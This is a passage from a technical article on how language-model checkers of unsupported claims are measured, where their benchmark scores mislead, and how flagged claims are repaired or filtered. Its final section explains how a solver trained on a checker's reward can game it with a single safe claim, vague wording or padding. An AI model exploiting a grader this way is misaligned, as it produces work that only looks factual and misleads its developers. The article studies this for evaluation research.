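Balanced accuracy gives an operator no basis for choosing between these two checkers, even though one misses almost a third of the bad responses and the other flags more than a quarter of the good ones.

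Which checker is better depends on how its verdicts are used. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses a language model to grade legal research against a list of requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human graders slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but it wrongly failed items more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them. Because a single wrongly failed item fails the whole answer, Gemini would reject many good answers when the list is long. The benchmark therefore uses GPT-5.4, whose errors were more evenly split between the two kinds.

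### How often a flag is right

Neither rate in balanced accuracy answers the question that a person reviewing flagged claims will ask, which is how many of the flags are right. That also depends on how common unsupported claims are. In RAGTruth's part of the test set, annotators marked 15,102 claims as supported and 1,269 as unsupported, or 7.8% of the total. Reader A keeps 92.7% of the supported claims and catches 78.9% of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore keeps 84.9% and catches 90.8%. Those rates give approximately these counts:

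| | Reader A | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 1,001 | 1,152 |
| Supported claims flagged (false alarms) | 1,102 | 2,280 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 34% |
| Unsupported claims passed (missed errors) | 268 | 117 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.8% | 87.8% |

GauntletScore has higher balanced accuracy than Reader A, but two out of three of its flags are wrong. It catches 151 more unsupported claims than Reader A and raises 1,178 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra unsupported claim caught. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a drug leaflet but too many for a search summary.

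If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake, then:

Share of flags that are right = u × c ÷ (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

The next table applies this formula to three rates of unsupported claims, with c and f held at their RAGTruth values. In practice, both would change with the material.

| Share of claims that are unsupported | Reader A's flags that are right | GauntletScore's flags that are right |
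|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 11% |
| 7.8% (RAGTruth) | 48% | 34% |
| 50% | 92% | 86% |

A test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims would make both checkers look far more precise than they would be on the output of a good solver, where most claims are supported. As solvers improve, a larger share of a checker's flags will be wrong, even if the checker stays the same.

A pass is much more reliable. Of all RAGTruth claims, 92.2% are supported, compared with 98.1% of those that Reader A passes and 99.1% of those that GauntletScore passes.

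### Wrong and disputed labels

All these figures depend on the human labels being correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 1,749 examples from the 11 LLM-AggreFact data sets and three others.

Four language models judged each example. The researchers set aside those where at least one model disagreed with the human label, and three further model judges examined the reasoning behind the disagreement. If all three judges found the reasoning complete, coherent and sound, two of the researchers read the example themselves. This left 344 examples for people to inspect:

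- In 117 (6.7% of the full set), the original label was wrong.
- In 159 (9.1%), the right label was debatable.
- In the other 68, the label was right and the model was wrong.

The real number of bad labels is probably higher, because nobody inspected an example if all four models agreed with its label.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the debatable examples, and scored the checkers again. MiniCheck, the small specialised checker, fell from second to fifth among the nine systems ranked. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and its macro F1 increased from 72.7 to 85.4.

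The correction may somewhat favour large general models. Reviewers considered only labels that such models had disputed, and they read a model's argument before deciding. Seo and colleagues excluded the four disputing models from the ranking, but models with similar training would tend to dispute the same labels. Two people had to agree that each label was wrong, so the errors were real, but a review that started from MiniCheck's disagreements might have found others.

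The labelling errors were concentrated in certain data sets, and most of them marked supported claims as unsupported. After correction, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA, while RAGTruth lost only 7 of its 50. A checker that correctly accepts a mislabelled claim is marked wrong. This may partly explain why all the leading systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, though the questions may also be hard.

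AggreFact-CNN is also where GauntletScore has its largest lead, scoring 76.5% compared with 70.1% for the next best system on the leaderboard. Without this data set, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6% on the published scores and GauntletScore averages 79.8%, about the same as Jev and d1-ultra. The claim that GauntletScore is level with the best checker therefore depends on 57 examples labelled unsupported, of which GauntletScore caught 33 and Reader A caught 21.

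Some of that lead is probably real. GauntletScore gave the right verdict on 15 of these claims that Reader A got wrong, and Hobbs and Hinson report that eight of them required reading a summary one sentence at a time to find a single wrong detail. But AI agents did that reading and no person checked it. A strict checker also scores higher when a supported claim has the wrong label, and this data set seems to have many such claims. Someone would have to relabel the 57 claims to find out how much of the lead remains.

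Even careful people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. *EJAI* (2026), which presents a system for questions about data centres and environmental justice, had two people judge whether claims were faithful to their sources, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, so it tends to be low when nearly all the claims are supported and both people almost always say "supported". But the low score still means that they seldom marked the same claims as unfaithful.

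The choice of judge also changed the baseline system's scores, even though the answers were the same. GPT-4o rated 98.4% of the system's claims as faithful, while GPT-6 Astra rated 90.6% as faithful. The share of citations rated accurate fell from 89.1% with GPT-4o to 84.4% with GPT-6 Astra. A published rate of unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's name and error rates.

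### What the benchmarks test

A checker can also score well because the test has few of the claims it tends to get wrong. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who did not work on CaVe-VLM-CoT, studied this in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on about 30,000 LLM-AggreFact claims, kept the 24,100 cases where its answer matched the human label, and sorted them by type of reasoning.

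In most cases, the model only had to find a passage that matched or contradicted the claim. Few cases required it to check a sequence of steps; the share was highest in RAGTruth, at about 0.9%. About half of the AggreFact-CNN cases required the model to combine facts from several places. More than 70% of the FactCheck-GPT cases required it to notice that the document lacked the information, compared with fewer than 1% in AggreFact-CNN.

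The researchers had dropped the roughly 21% of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. Many of these were probably the hardest, so the benchmark may require more difficult reasoning than the analysis suggests.

They also sorted the mistakes of their one-billion-parameter verifier by field.

| Field | Most common error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| General claims (LLM-AggreFact) | Accepting a claim because it shares words with the text | Failing to combine facts from several sentences |
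| Scientific claims (SciFact) | Demanding explicit evidence for every detail (41.4% of errors) | Misreading negation or time (32.8%) |
| Mathematics | Wrong arithmetic (43.2% of errors) | Demanding explicit evidence for every detail (25.0%) |

The verifier accepted too many of the general claims and rejected too many of the scientific ones, so raising the acceptance threshold to correct the first problem would make the second worse. A larger model would probably make different mistakes, so the table is better evidence that errors vary by field than a guide to a current model's mistakes.

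In the paper's opening example, this verifier does better than a larger one. The claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rejected the claim. The smaller verifier wrote out its reasoning and correctly accepted it.

But that reasoning includes the statement that 100°C "is equivalent to 100F". Two sentences later the verifier converts the temperature correctly to 212°F and reaches the right verdict. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would give this full marks, even though the explanation contains a false value that the verifier might use in another case. A verifier's explanation is itself a reasoning trace, with the same faults as the solver's, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

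A checker that does well on one part of a data set may do worse on another. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a small version of MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses before using it in a research assistant. The test measured AUROC, the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen good response higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.95 for answers to questions, but 0.71 and 0.72 for the two other kinds of text in the data set. The checker was suitable for the assistant, which answers questions, but the 0.95 would greatly overstate how well it checks summaries.

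The same is true of contradictions within a trace. When Liu and colleagues tested decision models on step-by-step reasoning from the ROSCOE data set, Jev missed 81% of the traces in which one step contradicted another. A good score for comparing claims with documents is therefore no evidence that a checker can test conclusions such as claim 6.

### Long documents

Checkers do worse with longer sources. On the LLM-AggreFact test set, Hobbs and Hinson report these scores:

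| Length of the source | Claims | GauntletScore | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 8,524 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| 200 to 399 words | 11,185 | 80.2% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| 400 to 799 words | 6,056 | 75.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| 800 words or more | 3,555 | 77.4% | 74.7% | 74.3% |

Length may not be the only cause, because each row contains a different mix of data sets. The longest category also starts at 800 words, less than two printed pages. A court decision or a set of medical guidelines can be fifty times longer, and we can learn little from these figures about how a checker would handle one. A checker that reads only a cited chunk of about 100 words avoids the problem, as long as the retriever found the right chunk.

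Long sources are harder partly because the evidence may be in several places. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck trailed the best general model mainly on two data sets that require several steps of reasoning. Training a small model on artificial multi-step examples improved its results on both and did not worsen them on the other data sets. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt also improved eleven of the twelve general models they tested. Benchmark scores for a model given only an instruction may therefore understate what it can do.

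### The verifier's own knowledge

A verifier needs knowledge from outside the document to accept that 212°F is 100°C, and nobody would object to it using that knowledge. But it makes an error if it accepts claim 4 based on outside knowledge of how long sturgeon grow, since Text 7 contains nothing about length. No sharp line separates these two uses of knowledge, which is one reason people disagree about labels.

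In about a fifth of the debatable examples that Seo and colleagues found, the right verdict depended on how much the reader was assumed to know. In one, a news report about football refers to "United", and the claim refers to the "Red Devils". The model accepted the claim because "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A person who did not know the nickname would find nothing in the report to connect the two. There is no way to decide which verdict is right unless the benchmark's instructions define how much a reader should know.

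When a verifier relies on its own knowledge more broadly, its verdicts become less reliable as well as harder to trace. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had language models judge claims from professional fact-checkers without giving them any evidence. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73.3%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B declined only about 10% and was 62.7% accurate. These models are old, and newer ones have more knowledge but may also be worse at ignoring it. A standard benchmark would not show this if most of its unsupported claims were also false.

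Testing this requires claims that are true but missing from the document, like claim 4. Demir and Canbaz wrote similar "not found" claims for court decisions, and models passed these more often than they passed refuted claims.

### The figures for CaVe-VLM-CoT's Verifier

Rao and colleagues report two main measures of their Verifier's quality. Decision correctness is how often its verdict of "verified" or "rejected" matched a reference label. Hallucination detection is how often it agreed with a second reference label on whether the trace contained substantial unsupported material. They tried a Verifier with 8 billion parameters before moving to one with 32 billion.

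| Measure | Science questions, 8B | Science questions, 32B | University questions (MMMU), 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision correctness | 9.9% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Hallucination detection | Not given | 30.9% | 23.4% |

No person labelled any of these traces. The reference label for a decision is "accept" only if the answer is right and the trace passes the thresholds for citation precision (0.7) and AIS (0.5). An entailment model with 184 million parameters calculates both scores, so the Verifier is being graded by a model about 170 times smaller. When the two models disagree, the Verifier may be right.

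The reference label can also be "accept" for a trace with serious faults, partly because a neutral citation still scores 0.5. A trace with two supporting citations and three neutral ones scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.7, which is enough for an "accept" label. A trace with three supporting citations and one that contradicts its claim also gets that label, with a precision of 0.75. If the Verifier found the contradiction and rejected the trace, as it should, its decision would be counted as wrong.

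The label is always "reject" when the final answer is wrong, even if every citation is good. The Verifier would then lose marks for correctly finding no problems with the citations.

Rao and colleagues describe 9.9% as well below a chance rate of 50%, and 52.5% as just above it. A coin toss would average 50%, but a verifier that always gives the same verdict can score much higher when one label is more common than the other. If the reference label were "accept" for 10% of traces, always accepting would score 10% and always rejecting would score 90%. The Verifier's 52.5% beats both strategies only if between 47.5% and 52.5% of the labels are "accept".

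The paper does not give this share, but its averages put limits on it. The calculation here is not from Rao and colleagues. The mean AIS score on the university questions was 0.153. If more than 30.6% of traces had scored above 0.5, they alone would have pushed the mean above 0.153, so at most 30.6% of the labels can be "accept". A verifier that rejected everything would therefore score at least 69.4%, compared with 67.0% for the actual Verifier.

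The same reasoning applies to hallucination detection, where a trace is labelled positive when more than 30% of its factual sentences lack support. On the science questions, the mean AIS score was 0.408, so at least 41.7% of traces must be positive. Flagging every trace would score at least 41.7%, while the Verifier scored 30.9%. The Verifier may have scored low because its instructions are lenient on partial support and common knowledge, whereas the entailment model counts many such sentences as unsupported.

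The small Verifier's very low score probably means that it accepted almost everything and that about 10% of the labels were "accept". It can't have rejected almost everything, because about 90% of the traces would then have to be labelled "accept", and only 74.7% of the answers were right. If it did accept almost everything, it was useless as a check, but a program that always rejected would have scored about 90%.

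The better evidence for the large Verifier is that the full system answered 87.1% of the science questions correctly with it, compared with 74.7% with the small one. However, the Verifier also records which answer it considers correct, and Rao and colleagues mention cases in which it overrode a correct answer from the Solver, an 11-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement may come from a larger model answering the questions itself, which would not show that it checks citations well. To measure that, people would have to label a few hundred claims from these traces, then report separately the share of supported claims kept and the share of unsupported claims caught.

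### Errors that models share

A verifier's average accuracy also overstates how well it will catch a solver's mistakes if the two tend to fail on the same claims. For example, a verifier that catches 80% of unsupported claims in a benchmark will catch fewer than 80% of the solver's mistakes if the passages that mislead the solver also tend to mislead the verifier.

Do Rosario and Atef compared two verifiers, Jev and GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims. Both were wrong on 66 of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have both been wrong on about 22. Astra passed 28 unsupported claims, and Jev also passed 24 of those, so adding Jev as a second check after Astra would have caught only four more.

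Wrong labels explain part of this overlap, because two models that are both right appear to share an error when the label is wrong. At the rate Seo and colleagues found, about 33 of the 495 labels would be wrong. Those labels could account for much of the excess, but probably not all of it, since that would require both models to contradict every one of them.

Models' errors overlap even more in a related task, grading answers against a list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two decision models and three general models on 5,003 such judgments. In the cases where Jev, one of the decision models, was wrong and most confident, the general models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, the figures were 86.5%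 and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

Most of these criteria used a scale, and on most of the scales Jev and the general models all gave lower marks than people did. Strict marking by all the models would produce many identical errors without any shared misunderstanding, so the overlap in errors may be smaller when the question is simply whether a text supports a claim. But the overlap fits earlier work that Rao and Callison-Burch summarise. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and reported in 2025 that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found, also in 2025, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

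In the extreme case, the solver is its own verifier. One method is to ask it the same question several times and distrust any statement that changes, but this can't distinguish a mistake the solver makes every time from reliable knowledge. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Verify when Uncertain* that such methods already perform almost as well as the best possible detector that uses only the repeated answers, so refining them further would help little.

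Favouritism is a separate risk. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a benchmark called FACTS Grounding that combines the scores of several judges, and refers to the tendency of a model to give higher scores to responses from its own family. Two recent tests did not find this:

- In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and a Qwen model looked for critical information in the same answers. Luna was the stricter judge for every model, and the difference was largest for GPT-6 Luna, from its own family. It found the information in 62% of cases there, compared with 82% for the Qwen judge.
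- *Legal Research Bench* reports that each judge agreed least with people on answers from its own provider's models, and concludes that there was no leniency. Low agreement alone doesn't establish that, since a judge that was too lenient towards its own family would also disagree with people.

Neither result rules out shared errors, because a verifier with no preference for the solver's company can still misread a passage in the same way as the solver. CaVe-VLM-CoT uses different model families for its Solver and Verifier, which is a sensible precaution, but Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the two make different mistakes.

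### What combining checkers adds

Combining several checkers improves accuracy only modestly, though it would remove most errors if the checkers made them independently. Majority voting, one of the more common methods, can reduce accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a majority vote of three judges did worse than the best judge alone because the two weaker judges could outvote it. The vote also cost about five times as much.

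RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro published in September 2026, learns how much weight to give each judge. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and uses their outputs to predict whether the panel will do better than its best single model. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a leading commercial model's, at about 1/64 of the price.

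Do Rosario and Atef reached a similar conclusion about a cascade in which Jev judges every claim and sends those with the least confident verdicts to Astra. The cascade scored 74.1%, against 73.8% for Astra alone, and cost a third as much. But it accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with Astra's 14.1%. If the cascade had sent Astra exactly the claims Jev got wrong, it would have scored 82.9%, still missing the 66 claims that both models got wrong.

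Their study also shows that a combined system can easily look better than it is. The cascade scored 75.8% when they chose its confidence threshold on the same claims they scored it on, but 74.1% when they chose the threshold on some of the claims and scored it on the rest. That 1.7-point difference is larger than the gap between first and sixth place on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

Liu and colleagues had more success with cascades made only of decision models, which beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of five types of error. They chose the settings using the test items, so they describe the result as optimistic. Rao and Callison-Burch found a gain of at most 2.7 points on their grading tasks, even when they chose the best thresholds in hindsight.

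Agreement between checkers still helps in judging an individual claim. GauntletScore's Readers A and B both found 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. On the other four-fifths of the claims, the two readers disagreed, doubted the claim or were not confident enough.

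## What to do with a flagged claim

The checks should flag claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the sturgeon trace, which need different repairs. The solver can correct claim 1 from the photograph and claim 3 from Text 4. Claim 5 needs a search for a text about barbels. Claim 4 also needs a source, but the system could delete the claim instead, because the answer does not depend on how long sturgeon grow.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that revises research reports by keeping supported claims, correcting contradicted ones, and qualifying or removing the rest. A system can also withhold the answer or send the claim to a person. Each option has a downside when the flag is wrong.

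| Response | Where it suits | Cost when the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Side details, such as claim 4 | The reader loses a sound statement, and later claims may lose their basis |
| Rewrite the claim | Contradicted claims, such as claim 3, when the evidence contains the right fact | A correct statement may become false |
| Search again | Unsupported claims that the answer needs | Time and computing, and new passages that may distract the solver |
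| Withhold the answer | Answers that could do serious harm if wrong | The reader loses a good answer |
| Ask a person | Important or doubtful cases | An expert's time |

Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags also teach people to ignore the checker. At the rates measured on RAGTruth, Reader A would flag about 13 of every 100 claims for human review and GauntletScore about 21, and most of the flagged claims would be sound. A reviewer can work faster when the claim, the cited passage and a proposed change are side by side. *RECTIFY* (2026) presents a tool of this kind for developers of retrieval systems. The tool proposes and tests repairs but leaves the decision to the developer, because some repairs need to be rejected or revised.

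### Deleting and rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares three automatic repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A verifier rejected 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in these answers. The first repair deleted the rejected claims, the second tried to replace each one with a matching piece of the source, and the third had a model rewrite each one. If a new version failed a second check or contained a number, date or name missing from the source, the system tried a simpler repair, and deleted the claim as a last resort.

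| Repair | Claims kept | Answers that Llama-3.1-70B judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the three disagreed widely about the percentage of answers that were still faulty. After rewriting, one judge still found fault with 65.2% of the answers and another with 97.7%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

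Deleting flagged claims left the fewest unsupported statements, but most of the verifier's flags were wrong, so deletion removed more good claims than bad ones. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong.

In one example, a claim gave the date of a woman's arrest and the prison term she faced, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while rewriting it kept the supported one. Deletion would have worked just as well if the system had split the claim first. Replacing a claim with source text sometimes produced a supported but irrelevant statement, as when a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere was replaced with a sentence about its menu.

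Rewriting can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* tested a system that wrote answers from memory, checked each claim against the guidelines and rewrote the ones it rejected. This reduced genuine errors in the final answers roughly tenfold, to 1.7%, but the correction step had introduced 17 of the remaining errors (35%). In most runs the system kept rewriting until the verifier flagged no more claims. That does not mean the answer was right, because the verifier had also flagged many correct claims.

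Whether correction helps overall depends on how good the first draft is. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) measured this on financial questions, where each answer had to meet a set of requirements. A general instruction to verify the draft fixed 8.1% of the requirements that the draft had missed and broke 6.7% of those it had met. If those rates stay the same, this kind of checking breaks more requirements than it fixes once a draft meets more than about 55% of them. The paper's own method, which first decides whether a draft needs repair, fixed 14.6% and broke 2.1%, raising that threshold to about 87%.

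A revision can also damage correct parts of the text. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) asked research agents to revise their own reports. After one agent, Sonar, reflected on its work, 68% of its revised reports had no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims per report. A system should therefore check the whole revised trace again, including the claims that passed the first time.

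### How errors add up over a response

A wrong flag costs little if it leads only to a second look at one claim. It costs much more if the system rejects the whole response because of it. Suppose a response has n supported claims, the checker keeps each of them with probability k, and its errors are independent. Then:

Chance that the whole response passes = kⁿ

On RAGTruth, Reader A keeps 92.7% of supported claims, so it would pass a response with ten supported claims 47% of the time (0.927¹⁰). GauntletScore keeps 84.9% and would pass the same response 19% of the time. A checker would have to keep about 99% of supported claims to pass nine out of ten such responses.

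An operator could instead reject a response only when it has at least two flagged claims. The table compares the two rules, using each system's RAGTruth rates for supported and unsupported claims.

| Response of ten claims | Reader A | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| All supported, passes if it has no flags | 47% | 19% |
| All supported, passes with up to one flag | 84% | 54% |
| One unsupported, passes if it has no flags | 11% | 2% |
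| One unsupported, passes with up to one flag | 58% | 26% |

The looser rule lets many more sound responses pass, but Reader A would then also pass more than half of the responses that contain one bad claim. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain responses, such as those with long sources. If so, the table understates how many sound responses would pass, but those that fail would tend to have several false alarms each.

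Severity levels work better than a simple count if they reflect what the answer depends on. When a conclusion rests on two supported claims, Reader A keeps both 86% of the time. The system could reject the trace only if one of those two is flagged, and delete or mark any other flagged claim. But the checker would then have to identify which claims the conclusion rests on, and it may get that wrong too.

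Lowering the threshold helps less than one might expect. When the verifier in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* required a support probability of at least 0.50, it kept 73% of the claims that annotators had not marked. At 0.10, it kept 81%. The chance that a sound response with ten claims will pass rises from 4% to 12%, but the share of unsupported claims that the verifier catches falls from 86% to 79%.

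A second checker can reduce false alarms much further. If two independent checkers both had Reader A's rates and a flag counted only when they agreed, a sound response of ten claims would pass 95% of the time, but the pair would catch only 62% of unsupported claims, down from 79% for one checker. Real checkers share many of their errors, so requiring agreement removes fewer false alarms and loses fewer correct flags than this.

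When missed errors matter more than false alarms, the system can act on a flag from any one of several checks. In the cardiology study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the known false claims, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each additional run can also add false alarms, so this rule suits a system that sends flagged claims for review better than one that deletes them.

### Removing claims until the response meets an error target

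An operator cannot tell from the thresholds above how often a filtered response will still contain an error. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that sets the threshold from a chosen error rate. It uses a set of responses with labelled claims to decide how many claims to remove from later responses.

To allow errors in at most a share α of responses, an operator follows these steps:

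1. Collect n responses, split them into claims, and give every claim a confidence score.
2. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each response, record V, the highest score that any of its unsupported claims received. If it has none, V is minus infinity.
4. Sort the n values of V from lowest to highest and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the k-th value as the threshold, and remove every claim in later responses that does not score above it.

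If the new response comes from the same kind of material as the labelled ones, its V is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that its V is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When V is no higher than the threshold, the filter removes every unsupported claim.

With 30 labelled responses and a target of 95%, k is 30. The threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim in the set received, so a single unsupported claim with a high score can make the filter remove almost every claim from later responses. With fewer than 19 labelled responses, the method can meet a 95% target only by removing every claim.

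The target applies to whole responses, and only on average. With a 95% target, at least 95 of 100 responses should contain no unsupported claims, but the method doesn't guarantee this for any particular question or for a difficult group of questions. An empty response also counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports six later tests with retrieval and a stricter target of 95%, which kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) describes their next test, of a system in which the model chooses its own searches. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna at the same target.

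| Question set | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Share of those answers that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 23.6% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 10.7% | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 43.2% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of all responses counted as fully supported, but most of them were empty. Among the non-empty responses, 89% were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering. Each set had only 60 questions. GPT-6 Luna also labeled its own claims, so the target limits how often Luna would find an unsupported claim, which may differ from how often a person would.

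The scoring method probably explains part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the search query. This measures relevance, not support, so good and bad claims can have similar scores, and a threshold that removes the bad ones also removes good ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model matched or outperformed language models' own confidence scores with less than a hundredth of the computing.

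They also tested new material that differed from the labelled set. Accuracy could fall below the target when the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from another model. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled set brought accuracy back to the target but left many more responses empty. An operator who changes the solver, the retriever or the type of question should therefore label new examples and set the threshold again.

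Removing one claim from a reasoning trace can also leave a later one without its basis. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) record which steps depend on which, and remove a step if any step it needs is missing. On competition mathematics, they kept close to 80% of the claims at a 90% target. In the sturgeon trace, this rule would remove claim 6 along with claim 1, leaving no answer even though claim 6 is right.

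The remaining steps can still be a useful starting point for a new attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. At a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the remaining steps formed a connected argument, but only to 26% when the filter had judged each step separately. At a 90% target, the error rates were 11% and 17% respectively.

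### The retry loop in CaVe-VLM-CoT

CaVe-VLM-CoT starts a new search instead of deleting or editing a flagged claim. For each fault, the Extractor receives a feedback record with four parts: the failing claim, the type of fault, what the cited evidence contains, and a suggested search direction. It also receives its earlier queries, so it can avoid repeating them, and a history of previous attempts. The Solver then writes a new trace from the new evidence.

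The record for claim 4 might include a note that Text 7 covers only diet and a suggestion to search for the maximum length of sturgeon. A search makes sense when evidence is missing, but claim 3 needs only a correction.

Minor faults, unlike major ones, trigger a new attempt only when the Verifier's confidence is medium or low, so some remain in the trace. The loop ends when the Verifier accepts a trace or after the third attempt, whatever the verdict, so the final trace can still contain known faults.

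Repeated attempts also make the check more lenient. Suppose a checker with Reader A's rates rejects any trace with a flagged claim, each trace has ten claims, and the verdicts on different attempts are independent. If all the claims are supported, the chance that at least one attempt passes rises from 47% with one attempt to 85% with three. If every trace contains one unsupported claim, the chance rises from 11% to 29%. New evidence should improve later traces, but some will pass only because the checker had another chance to miss the fault.

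Rao and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions on the 1,000 ScienceQA questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Factual sentences supported (AIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 73.0% | 12.5% |
| With the Extractor and Retriever | 70.4% | 31.8% |
| Full system | 87.1% | 40.8% |

Retrieval improved support but lowered accuracy slightly, which Rao and colleagues attribute to distracting passages. The full system then gained 16.7 points in accuracy. But it added the Citation Injector, the Verifier and the retry loop at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The Injector only adds citations to a finished trace, so it probably had little direct effect on the answers.

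With the 8-billion-parameter Verifier, the gain over retrieval alone was only 4.3 points. Rao and colleagues conclude that the larger Verifier gives better feedback, which leads to better searches. Their measure of feedback quality rose from 0% to 27.4%, but 27.4% is still low for such a large gain.

The larger Verifier may also have answered some of the questions itself, since its output includes a "Verified Answer", either one of the answer options or "inconclusive". Testing the Verifier alone on the 1,000 questions would show how much of the 87.1% it could reach without the loop. Testing a version that makes three attempts without feedback would show how much comes from trying again.

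The most common remaining fault also involves this answer field. The Verifier sometimes rejects a trace but marks the answer as inconclusive, which overrides the Solver's correct answer and leaves the system with none. Rao and colleagues suggest keeping the Solver's answer in these cases, which would need no new training. The system could still warn the reader that the reasoning had failed the check.

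### Other tests of searching again

*PANINI-DR* (2026) gives clearer evidence that verification can improve answers. It tests a research agent with and without a step that checks each finding before the agent uses it later. The checks raised the agent's score from 57.3 to 73.3 on 150 difficult questions, and from 69.5 to 79.5 on 200 questions from another benchmark. Both versions used the same underlying model and search tools, so the gain cannot be explained by a larger model answering the questions.

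But the checks also prompted more research. On the 150 questions, the median amount of text the model read rose from 453,000 to 1,042,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the gain may come from this extra reading, and the agent without checks might also have done better with a larger budget.

A system can save money by searching only where it is unsure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model prefers "true" or "false" for a claim, and whether its explanations stay consistent when it has to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. If both measures are high, the model answers from memory. If one is low, it runs a targeted search, and if both are low, it runs a longer one. With GPT-4o, this method reached an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims in one benchmark,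 compared with 0.66 for an earlier adaptive method. A verifier of cited traces can use such scores to decide how far to search, but it still has to compare the claim with the source.

### Using the checker's score as a training reward

A developer can also use a checker to train the solver. In reinforcement learning, the solver writes many responses, and training makes responses like the high-reward ones more likely. If the reward comes from a checker, the solver may learn to write better-supported claims, or it may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes and the way the score is calculated.

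If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a response can earn full marks with one safe claim. Vague claims are also safer than precise ones, since "sturgeon can grow large" is easier to support than "sturgeon can reach four metres". Rewarding the number of supported claims prevents very short responses but encourages padding. With S supported claims out of T, one method uses S ÷ (1 + T) as the main part of its reward. This gives 0.45 to a response with five supported claims out of ten, and 0.63 if the response adds five true but irrelevant claims.

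Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced this method and four others for training models to be more factual. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and tested the results on four sets of questions. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. They used less training than some of the original papers, including a tenth of the steps for the method with the S ÷ (1 + T) reward, so longer training might have had more effect.

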